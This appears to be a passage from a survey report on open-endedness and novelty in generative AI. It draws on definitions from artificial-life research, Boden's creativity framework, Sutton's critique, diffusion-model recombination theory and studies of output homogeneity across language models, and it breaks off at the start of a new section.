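# Open-endedness in AI: can prompted generative models produce genuinely new outputs?

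## What counts as new, and what makes a system open-ended

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without settling on a final answer. The usual example is biological evolution. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe evolution as a single run of a single algorithm that produced all of nature, and contrast it with ordinary machine-learning programs, which stop after returning one or a few solutions. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike processes in software, have tried for decades to write a program with the same property. More recently, researchers have asked whether generative models can have it.

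A generative model learns from examples to produce similar text, images or code. Its input, called a prompt, specifies what to produce. Some researchers conclude that such a model can only return what its training data and the prompt already contain. Others hold that it can produce new things, at least when a surrounding process tests its outputs and selects the next prompt. They disagree partly because "new" has several meanings.

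### From a prompt to an output

The most familiar generative models are large language models. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then samples a token, drawing it at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77. The prompt is the starting text. It changes the probabilities but not the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training.

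A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/τ), where τ is the temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with three words that might follow "The dog chased". When τ is 1, scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" above 0.85. Raising τ to 2 reduces it to about 0.5 and increases the probability of "car" to nearly 0.2.

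*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no positive temperature reduces a token's probability to zero. Under plain sampling, every possible text therefore has some chance of appearing, but that chance can be tiny. If a text has a hundred tokens and the model gives each of them a one in ten chance, the text will appear on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Developers also usually exclude unlikely tokens, by keeping only the *k* likeliest (top-k sampling) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold such as 0.9 (top-p sampling). Whether a model could ever produce something new therefore matters much less than how likely it is to do so, and whether anything around the model would pick out the new output.

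An outer loop picks out new outputs. It is the process around a model that chooses what to ask, evaluates the answers, stores some of them and asks again. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a clear example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it maintains a population of programs, each a possible solution to a given problem. A language model writes new candidates, and a scorer, in this case ordinary code, runs each one and gives it a numerical score. The population improves over repeated rounds, in a process modelled on natural selection.

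According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve still provides a problem statement, an initial program (typically a naive one) and the scoring function, which the system cannot modify. So an outer loop need not choose its own objective, the target or measure that the search tries to satisfy. The model doesn't necessarily run the search either. *AgentDiscover* (2026) notes that in systems like AlphaEvolve the model only proposes candidates inside a loop that humans designed, while in some newer systems a coding agent reads the record of earlier attempts and decides what to change next.

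### Four things that can be new

An output can be new in its wording, in the idea it expresses, as a solution to a known problem, or as a problem that nobody had posed.

New wording is easy to produce. A language model can write a limerick about the drainage rules of a small town in seconds, and very probably nobody has written that text before. A new idea is still new when it is put in other words or another language. A solution is new when it answers a stated question that had no answer, or beats the best answer so far, and a proof checker or a benchmark can often determine whether it does. A new problem gives people or machines something different to work on. For example, somebody had to ask whether four colors are enough for every map before anybody could prove that they are.

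The rest of this report uses these four labels because people often offer evidence for one kind of newness as evidence for another. For example, a program that finds a denser packing of circles has produced a new solution, but that doesn't show it would have thought of the problem itself.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, similarly distinguish solving problems within a frame from changing the frame. By a frame they mean the concepts in which one can write a solution, the solutions that the search can reach, and the standard of success. They argue that we can learn little about the second activity from benchmarks, which fix the task, the form of the answer, and the test. For a new concept to change the frame, they require that it make a family of solutions shorter in total, even after counting the length of the concept's own description. It must also make it possible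 to solve some tasks that no search of the same size could solve without it. "Number" and "entropy" are among their examples of concepts that reorganized what people could describe. Such a concept is both a new idea and a source of new problems, so the four labels can overlap.

### New to whom, and by what route

Anyone who calls an idea new also has to say to whom it is new. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artifacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep with someone knitting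 up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the image first, so the girl's remark is P-creative but not H-creative. Boden adds that the girl might deserve less credit if an adult had been encouraging her to speak figuratively and had mentioned some of the key ideas.

The test is hard to apply to a language model. *Macbeth* is almost certainly in the training data, so the same sentence from a model would not be evidence of novelty. For a less famous image, we would have to search the data before calling it new even to the model. A prompt can also easily provide the same help as the helpful adult.

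Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea (*Computer Models of Creativity*, 2009). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did in describing the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style or theory, as a chess player or a composer of sonnets does. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style or theory itself, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, had to drop the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

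Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, because any change of rule, even a trivial one, permits something that the old rules excluded. Someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental, so a claim that a system has "transformed" a field is partly a judgment about how much the change mattered.

Boden observes that a computer can combine stored concepts at random forever, but that it is hard to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are worth having. On her account, programs in 2009 lacked the rich store of worldly and cultural knowledge that people draw on. That diagnosis is now dated because large language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, but pruning is still a problem.

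### Earlier definitions of open-endedness

Producing one novel output is different from continuing to produce them. Artificial-life researchers first tried to measure continued novelty directly. Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics" to do this in 1992, and a simulated world named Geb later met the test's highest standard. Yet Stanley and colleagues recall that anyone watching could see that Geb and its rivals fell far short of nature. The result started a debate about what "open-endedness" meant.

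Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, asked what an evolving world must contain. They proposed four necessary conditions:

- Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
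- The size and complexity of individuals must have no ceiling in principle.

Soros and Stanley tested the second condition in Chromaria, a simulated world of colored creatures. A creature can reproduce only if it finds a spot whose colors match its own and plants itself there. Planted creatures add their colors to the landscape, which creates new spots for others. Soros and Stanley ran ten simulations in which creatures could sense one another and ten in which they could not, each for 50,000 reproductions. With sensing, the population spread and diversified in every run; without it, evolution stagnated and the measured spread of behavior was less than half as large. The experiment supports only this condition, and only in Chromaria. The researchers did not test the other three conditions and left open whether all four together are sufficient.

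A definition can also depend only on a system's outputs, whatever mechanism produces them. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended for an observer if, after any moment, it will at some later moment produce something new to that observer. This implies an infinite time horizon and infinitely many distinct products. The definition is also very permissive, since a naive observer would consider a program open-ended if it set itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. Sigaud and colleagues suggest more demanding observers as one remedy. Another is to require a stream of new kinds of goal, which would exclude the counting program because its goals are all of the same kind.

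### Novel and learnable

Most later work uses the definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). It formalizes Lisa Soros's remark that an open-ended system keeps surprising us, but in a way that makes sense in retrospect. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. *L(t, T)* is the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

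**Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T > t*, there is a *T′ > T* such that *L(t, T′) > L(t, T)*.

**Learnability:** for every *T* and all *t < t′ < T*, *L(t′, T) < L(t, T)*.

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, every artifact would eventually be followed by one that the observer predicts less well. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always improves the observer's predictions of later artifacts. The simplest error that satisfies both is *L(t, T) = T − t*, which rises by one with each later artifact and falls by one with each artifact the observer studies. A system that counts upward is not open-ended, because an observer who has worked out the rule predicts every later number perfectly.

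Two examples of a television set show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first set shows uniform random noise. An observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, so the set is learnable, but it isn't novel because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The second set is repeatedly switched by remote control to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the set isn't learnable because past patterns carry no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't help the observer predict it.

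Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design novel, but it cannot learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised by the designs and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien who already knows all about aircraft understands the designs but finds nothing new in them. The same holds for real systems such as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy would find none of its play novel, while an average player would at some point stop being able to learn from it.

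The definition depends on an observer but is not arbitrary, because once the observer is fixed, an experimenter can measure how surprising and learnable a system's products are, for example by testing how well people predict the next one. The observer also determines what counts as interesting by choosing which prediction errors matter. A research student who reads a laboratory's papers in order, for example, will try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to make this choice in advance, without knowledge of the system. They admit that their learnability condition is strict, since a single artifact that misled the observer would violate it, and they suggest a weaker version in which such setbacks need only be improbable.

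Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. They put its horizon at about a month of training, when its novelty began to level off. The observer's memory can also set a limit. Someone who reads progressively harder Wikipedia articles will find new and learnable material for a long time, until their memory fills up. If they have forgotten what a derivative is, their earlier reading won't help them understand an article on the chain rule. A fixed body of knowledge can therefore seem inexhaustible because it is broad and the observer forgets. But Hughes and colleagues say a model trained once on a fixed dataset is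 not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their definition but places current systems on a continuum, with static models at one end and language models with lasting memory somewhere along it.

Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, read the definition as a description of creativity, which psychologists commonly define as originality together with effectiveness or value. The definition covers originality but does little to capture value. A system could satisfy it by showing its observer an endless series of learnable theorems that nobody has any use for. Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that open-ended systems could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

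Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise a related objection, that an agent can generate novel and learnable behavior forever without getting better at anything. Their definition is based on the minimum information about its environment that an agent needs to earn a given amount of reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which this minimum grows in proportion to time. A slot machine with a thousand levers is not open-ended, since about ten bits are enough to identify the best lever. Their example of an open-ended environment resembles an endless row of switches. The average switch gives a negative reward, but a minority give positive rewards, so there is always another good switch to find. The proofs cover only simple environments of this sort, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives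 a reward. Someone must also supply the reward, so the definition covers systems that keep finding better solutions to a problem they were given, but not systems that come up with new problems.

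## Can a model trained on examples make something both new and good?

A system cannot keep producing new and interesting things unless it can produce one. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for work on reinforcement learning (training a program with rewards), argued in June 2026 that ordinary generative AI fails at this first step. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

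1. A generative model learns from examples and produces outputs that resemble them.
2. A good output usually owes its quality to the examples. A new output goes beyond the examples, and the model cannot tell whether it is any good.
3. Discovery needs variation, evaluation and selective retention. That is, a system must generate different options, test them, and keep using the ones that work.
4. A generative model varies its outputs but does not test them, so it cannot make discoveries by itself.

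Sutton illustrates the second premise with an old joke about research that is both novel and good, except that "the parts that are good are not novel" and the novel parts are not good.

Taken literally, the joke means that no output of a generative model is ever both new and good. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that a model can't recognize such an output when it produces one. Sutton also says that novelty "flickers into existence" and is lost if its value goes unrecognized. This fits the weaker claim, because nothing of value would be lost if new outputs were never good.

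### A long sum and fifty million pairs

Addition is enough to refute the strict claim. The sum of 48,207,316,559,204,871 and 35,916,482,073,665,318 is 84,123,798,632,870,189. There are about 8 × 10³³ pairs of 17-digit numbers, so a training set can contain only a minute fraction of their sums. A model that correctly adds two such numbers has very probably produced something new, and the answer is good because it is right. A random guess would succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so the model must have learned a rule from other sums and applied it. The rule comes from the examples, as Sutton's second premise implies, but it also covers cases that are not among them, so an output can follow from the data without being in it.

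AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that scientists had determined in the laboratory, and it predicts structures that nobody has measured. Sutton lists it among the systems capable of "true discovery", yet it has no game result or proof checker to show whether a prediction is right. It attaches a confidence estimate to each prediction, but it learned to make those estimates from examples too.

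The result of a calculation is still only modestly new. Budd and Scarfe point out that someone can learn from a calculator that 127,763 × 44,554 = 5,692,352,702, but nobody would call the calculator intelligent for it. The answer is a new solution to a familiar type of problem, and anyone who knew the rule could have worked it out. Sutton is more concerned with new ideas, for which there may be no rule to apply.

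The hard part of coming up with new ideas is the pruning that Boden described. Ten thousand concepts form 49,995,000 pairs, and probably nobody has written about most of them. A short program could list them all in seconds, but the list wouldn't show which pairs are worth anything. A person judging one pair a minute, without sleeping, would need 95 years. There are more than 166 billion combinations of three concepts.

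A language model does better than the short program because it has learned which things people mention together and how they connect them. Its probabilities work as a crude filter. But a high probability means only that a text resembles what people write, and a good new idea may not resemble it. One example is Move 37, a famous move by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the move as highly effective but vanishingly unlikely for a professional player. A program that only imitated professionals would almost never have played it. AlphaGo could choose it because it also estimated which moves lead to wins.

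### Where the evaluation comes from

Sutton accepts that evaluation can come from outside the model. A person can pick the best of several generated images, or a program can check whether a proof is valid or whether code runs. Besides AlphaFold and AlphaGo, Sutton exempts AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and Claude Code, which writes and runs software. The Decoder reports that his criticism covers only models that do not evaluate their own output as they run. It is an open question how far the exemption extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

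Lin distinguishes a model as it comes out of its first training from the product people use, which may include further training, tools, search and a memory. Sutton's conclusion applies only to a model without these additions, and most systems now attempting research have at least one of them. In one of Lin's examples, a language model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A separate section covers what happens when developers add an automatic scorer through reinforcement learning or evolutionary search.

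Budd and Scarfe argue that if someone has to sift through a thousand outputs to find a good one, that person is the source of anything interesting in it. They discuss GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could produce a passable stanza among pages of junk. They add that people also find patterns in clouds, which doesn't make the clouds creative.

A person who selects from a model's outputs probably supplies little of the detail in them. Lin describes how the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with the image model DALL·E and exhibited roughly 20. Choosing one image in 5,000 supplies about 12 bits of information, equivalent to answering 12 yes-or-no questions. By comparison, a grid of just 32 by 32 black or white pixels takes 1,024 bits to specify. If the model had produced images of random pixels, Miller could have looked at 100,000 without finding a recognizable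 picture. He also wrote and revised detailed prompts, which supplied more information than the final choice did, but most of the detail in the pictures still came from the model and its training data. Bits don't measure value, however, and Miller's contribution may well have decided whether the pictures were worth exhibiting.

Larger studies of artists fit this division of labor, with the model mostly supplying volume and the results depending heavily on who was choosing. Lin cites a dataset of more than four million artworks in which the average novelty of content fell among people who used AI, while the novelty of the best work rose for those who explored widely. Other artists gave the most favorable ratings to people who brought their own ideas and filtered the model's outputs. A follow-up study of 31,076 creators found that AI users covered more new ground in total because they produced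 more, although a smaller share of their works was historically new.

Lin also rejects the slogan that a language model returns "the average of the internet". Rare continuations remain possible, and bland answers often result from developers' later choices, such as a low sampling temperature or training that favors safe phrasing. This doesn't show that the rare continuations are good, so it is a better reply to the charge of sameness than to Sutton.

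### Interpolation and extrapolation

Many critics say that generative models can interpolate but not extrapolate. Interpolation means estimating something between known examples, and extrapolation means estimating something beyond them. If we know the prices of houses of 50 and 100 square meters, we interpolate to price a house of 75 and extrapolate to price one of 500.

Budd and Scarfe give a version of this argument that starts from compression. A language model has far too few weights to store every sequence of words it might be given, so it has to compress its training data. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whom they interviewed, notes that compression brings some generalization, in that sequences that never occurred in the data receive a probability above zero. Budd and Scarfe accept that this produces new combinations, but call the result "quasi-creativity" because it rearranges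 existing ideas without adding one. They think real creativity requires understanding how the borrowed ideas developed, so that one can extend them to unfamiliar cases. They rely partly on Kenneth Stanley's hypothesis about how networks represent what they learn, which a later section covers.

The Creativity Index, a measure from the Allen Institute for AI, scores the originality of a text's wording by how hard the text is to reconstruct from snippets of existing text. Professional writers and historical figures scored consistently higher than language models, and training on human preferences lowered the models' scores further. This is good evidence that the models' phrasing was more derivative, but much weaker evidence about their ideas or solutions, since a mathematician can write a new proof entirely in stock phrases.

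In October 2025 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and colleagues gave several reasoning models puzzles that depend on simple abstract rules. The best score was 77.7%, compared with 73% for people. But when the researchers asked for the rule behind each answer, they found that the models' correct answers relied on an unintended rule more often than people's did. A solver who finds the right answer by a superficial rule may fail on the next puzzle, a weakness we would expect if the interpolation argument is right. Budd and Scarfe concede that newer models might do better.

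Budd and Scarfe's evidence from mathematics became outdated sooner. In January 2026 they quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that reasoning models had "told us nothing profound we didn't know already", but later that year AI systems settled several famous open problems. Budd and Scarfe had already made an exception for models paired with outside critics, such as AlphaEvolve. They argue that the critic supplies the understanding the model lacks, but also limits the system to what the critic can test.

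In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) try to define the limit exactly. They place a task beyond a model's novelty horizon if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or information from after the training data ends. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

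The convex hull of the training data is a doubtful limit on what a model can do well. An example lies outside the hull if it exceeds the range of the training data on even one feature. Suppose each example has 100 independent features, and a new example has a 1% chance of exceeding the known range on each. Then about 63% of new examples lie outside the hull, although nearly all of them are ordinary. If leaving the hull meant failure, models would fail at most everyday requests. It matters more how far outside the hull an example lies and whether a learned rule still holds there.

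Kimuya and colleagues tested their claim on an electrical circuit in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit. They asked a language model to write a program that would generate measurements from this circuit. One prompt gave only basic values such as the supply voltage, and the other described the full experimental procedure. Separate sensor readings of voltage and current never fit a formula perfectly, and in the real data the typical mismatch was 5.78 × 10⁻³ ohms. In the generated data it was 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, about the size of a computer's rounding error, which suggests that the program had calculated one quantity from another. The program written from the full procedure also kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, so it missed the range in which the diodes take effect.

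The experiment shows that a plausible program cannot replace a measurement, which matters to anyone considering generated data, but it is weaker evidence about novelty. The task meets all three of the researchers' conditions at once, so the failure doesn't show which condition caused it. A physicist who had to write down readings without touching the circuit would also be inventing them. AI systems also settled several well-known conjectures in October and November 2026, around the time the paper appeared, which is a problem for its general conclusion that language models cannot pass a horizon that discovery requires them to pass. Either those proofs lay inside the horizon, which then leaves room for major discoveries, or systems built on language models can pass it. A defender of the conclusion could credit the proof checkers used with the models, and Kimuya and colleagues do recommend combining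 language models with symbolic systems.

### How an image model recombines its examples

Budd and Scarfe also argue that generative models are original only by accident. Training rewards a model for matching its data, and a perfect match would be a copy, so the model produces something new only because it copies imperfectly. They compare it to a person who tries to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory, fails, and so has technically written a new book.

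For one type of model, researchers have worked out what the miss consists of. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to each training image until nothing else is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it in the direction that the network calculates. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with what a perfect network would do. Let *x* be the noisy image, *y* a training image, and *a* a number that falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. The ideal direction is

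*s(x)* = Σ *W(y|x)* · (√*a* · *y* − *x*) / (1 − *a*),

where the sum runs over all the training images and *W(y|x)* is the probability that *x* started out as *y*. Each training image thus pulls the noisy image towards itself, and the likelier it is to be the original, the harder it pulls. As *x* moves closer to one training image, that image becomes likelier still and pulls harder. The process ends with an exact copy. A perfect diffusion model can therefore produce nothing new.

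Real networks fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli study convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding windows. These networks are local, meaning that the change to each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. They are also translation equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network has no direct information about where in the image a pixel is. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best possible directions under these constraints. A model constrained only by equivariance could produce only shifted copies of training images. If locality were the only constraint, the model could combine parts of different training images, but each part would have to stay in its original place. With both constraints, each small patch of the new image becomes more like the training patch it most resembles, wherever that patch appears in any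 training image, and the result is a mosaic of training patches.

The simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model would produce only those two. A local model with windows of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority color of the window around it. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if each is at least two pixels wide. On a grid of 32 by 32 pixels whose edges wrap around, these stripes alone give almost 4.9 million images, and blobs and other shapes add many more.

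Kamb and Ganguli then tested whether trained networks behave this way. They adjusted their formula's window size to match a network's, gave both the same starting noise, and compared the resulting images. For the best network on each of four standard sets of small images, the median *r²* was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Networks trained on pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms, and the formula often produced the same mistakes from the same noise. In the last stages of generation, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation at one trouser leg doesn't depend on how many other legs there are.

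Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the theory to images in which each pixel takes one of a few discrete values. Without the constraints, the model copied its training images. In every run with two, four or eight possible values, more than 98.8% of the final image matched the nearest training image. With the constraints, trained networks mostly agreed with the theory, but less so as the windows grew. For color photographs reduced to eight values per pixel, the network and the formula ranked the same value highest in 92% of cases with windows 3 pixels wide, and in 82% with windows 7 pixels wide. Larger windows have many more possible contents, so a training set covers a smaller share of them. Bechara and colleagues conclude that creativity in these models follows from how the models work and is "not a failure to learn the data".

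That conclusion partly answers the comparison with *The Lord of the Rings*. The network fails to meet its training objective, but it fails in a regular way that lets it combine old parts into an enormous number of new images. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity. It also fits Sutton's weaker claim rather well, because the same procedure produces both normal and three-legged trousers, and no step checks the finished picture.

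The theory covers only some diffusion models and no language models. Many image models include attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. For one such network, the formula's median *r²* fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 Kamb and Ganguli got by assuming pure copying. In many of that network's images, attention seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object against a smoother background. Researchers have also proposed other reasons why models don't copy. For example, *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026), which studies subtler kinds of memorization, cites work showing that a smoother set of directions makes a model interpolate between groups of training examples.

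Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, think the main reason is simply that developers stop training before copying begins. They cite two studies which found that the training time before a model starts copying grows in proportion to the size of its dataset, so a model trained on a very large dataset may never start copying. In their own experiments, which used between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs, larger datasets delayed copying and larger networks began copying sooner. The design of these networks evidently didn't prevent them from memorizing. The two explanations are compatible, since a network may learn local patterns first and whole images only after much more training.

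Marion and Wu also separate the two qualities in Sutton's joke. They call a model's outputs novel if they are not copies of training data, and faithful if they match the true distribution from which the data came. Pure noise is novel but not faithful, and a copy is the reverse. Their networks went through a phase of producing new images of reasonable quality, so a model can have both qualities at once. However, the standard measures of image quality did not detect when a network went from producing new images to producing copies, so a developer who watched only those measures could mistake the copies for new images.

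### Can computation add anything?

With Kamb and Ganguli's formula, anyone who has the training images and the starting noise can predict roughly what the network will produce. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about every model trained once on a fixed dataset. The model learned the distribution of its data, so an observer can learn it too and eventually know everything about the outputs except what is due to random sampling. Like the television set that shows uniform noise, the model then produces outputs that are random but no longer novel by Hughes and colleagues' definition.

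This argument concerns an endless supply of novelty, so it doesn't conflict with the long sum or the image mosaics. It also requires an observer who can model the whole dataset, which no human reader of a large language model's output can do. Hughes and colleagues concede that the argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the dataset stays fixed, but developers periodically retrain models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions with people. The second is that the model's output depends only on its training. A language model also responds to its context, meaning the prompt and anything else a program gives it, and Hughes and colleagues accept that this "breaks the logic". They write that with some external measure of validity, a system could in principle use the context to keep recombining concepts in an open-ended way. The argument therefore doesn't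 apply to a model inside an outer loop that keeps supplying new contexts.

An objection from information theory seems to rule out even that, unless the loop brings in something from outside. In Claude Shannon's theory, the entropy *H(X)* is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process *X*. For any fixed calculation *f*, *H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)*, so processing data can lose information but never add any. A model's weights, prompt and the random numbers used in sampling determine its output, so the output contains no information beyond them. The same reasoning suggests that developers gain nothing by training a model on text that another model generated.

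If this objection applied without restriction, mathematicians would never have told us anything new either, because the axioms of arithmetic determine all the theorems that follow from them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives AlphaZero as another example. The rules of Go and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both short, and the program used no human games. So by the classical measures it learned almost nothing, although it became superhuman and its trained network is large.

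Finzi and colleagues reply that the classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already know every consequence of the rules. A real observer has to work them out. Their example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules repeatedly switch the cells of a grid on or off. Recognizable objects emerge, such as small shapes called gliders that travel across the grid. An unlimited observer could just run the rules and would not need the concept of a glider, but an observer with less computing power predicts the grid better by learning what kinds of objects there are and how they behave, and in doing so can learn structure that does not appear in the rules.

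Their measure of this structure, epiplexity, is based on the shortest total description of the data that an observer with limited computing time can use. The description has two parts: a model of the data, and the details that the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the model, while the length of the remaining details measures how random the data is for that observer. A pseudorandom number generator shows why the two parts must be kept separate. It stretches a short secret number into a long string that no efficient program can tell apart from a random one. For a limited observer, this creates a great deal of randomness but no structure to learn, whereas the Game of Life can create both.

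The reply removes the general objection, because computation can produce something new for any real observer to learn. It also qualifies the argument from fixed datasets. Someone who can model a set of axioms doesn't necessarily know every theorem that follows from them, so a person or a machine could keep learning new things by working out the consequences of a fixed text. But Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure will help with any particular task, so someone still has to decide which consequences are worth having.

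Computation also cannot replace observation. The readings from Kimuya and colleagues' circuit depended on the particular diodes and sensor, so no textbook calculation could have predicted them exactly. A model can use such facts only if somebody measures them and puts them into its training data or prompt.

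## What the prompt fixes and what the model adds

A prompt *x* fixes the probability *P(y|x)* that a language model will give each possible answer *y*, but not which answer it gives. A single answer reveals little about this distribution, but researchers can see where the probability is concentrated by giving the model the same prompt many times. Some answers are so rare that nobody could find them by repeating the prompt, and a good new idea may well be one of them.

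### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured on a large scale how concentrated language models' outputs are. From real conversations between users and chatbots, they collected 26,070 requests that have many acceptable answers, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, which left room for variety.

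The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured how closely two lists agree by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

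Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how similar answers are when they express different ideas. As a rough reference point, Jiang and colleagues give only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and usually some vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. Even these answers had a median similarity between 0.70 and 0.72.

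Much of the measured sameness thus comes from the prompt, but not all of it. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of all pairs did, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, though less than the raw similarity suggests. The 0.70 baseline may itself be too high, because it comes from models' answers and could include a style that models share.

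The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups on a two-dimensional map of the answers, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, some of which offered several metaphors, a river appeared in 80.5%, and a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver appeared in 13% to 19% each. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The answers are still very repetitive, but they include a long tail of rarer metaphors alongside the favorite. Since the models can already produce these alternatives, a better prompt or sampling method might bring them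 out.

Neither study shows that models repeat themselves more than people do. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so in most of its answers may be faithfully reproducing human habits. Models should be compared with a group of people, because one person asked fifty times for a metaphor would soon run short of ideas. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) notes that diversity is hard for individual humans too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

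Some evidence suggests that people who write with a model's help produce less varied work as a group. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved readers' ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and another in which people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, produced less varied content. We should expect this if many writers draw on one distribution, because they each get a decent suggestion but it is much the same for all of them.

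### Ten words that differ but fit

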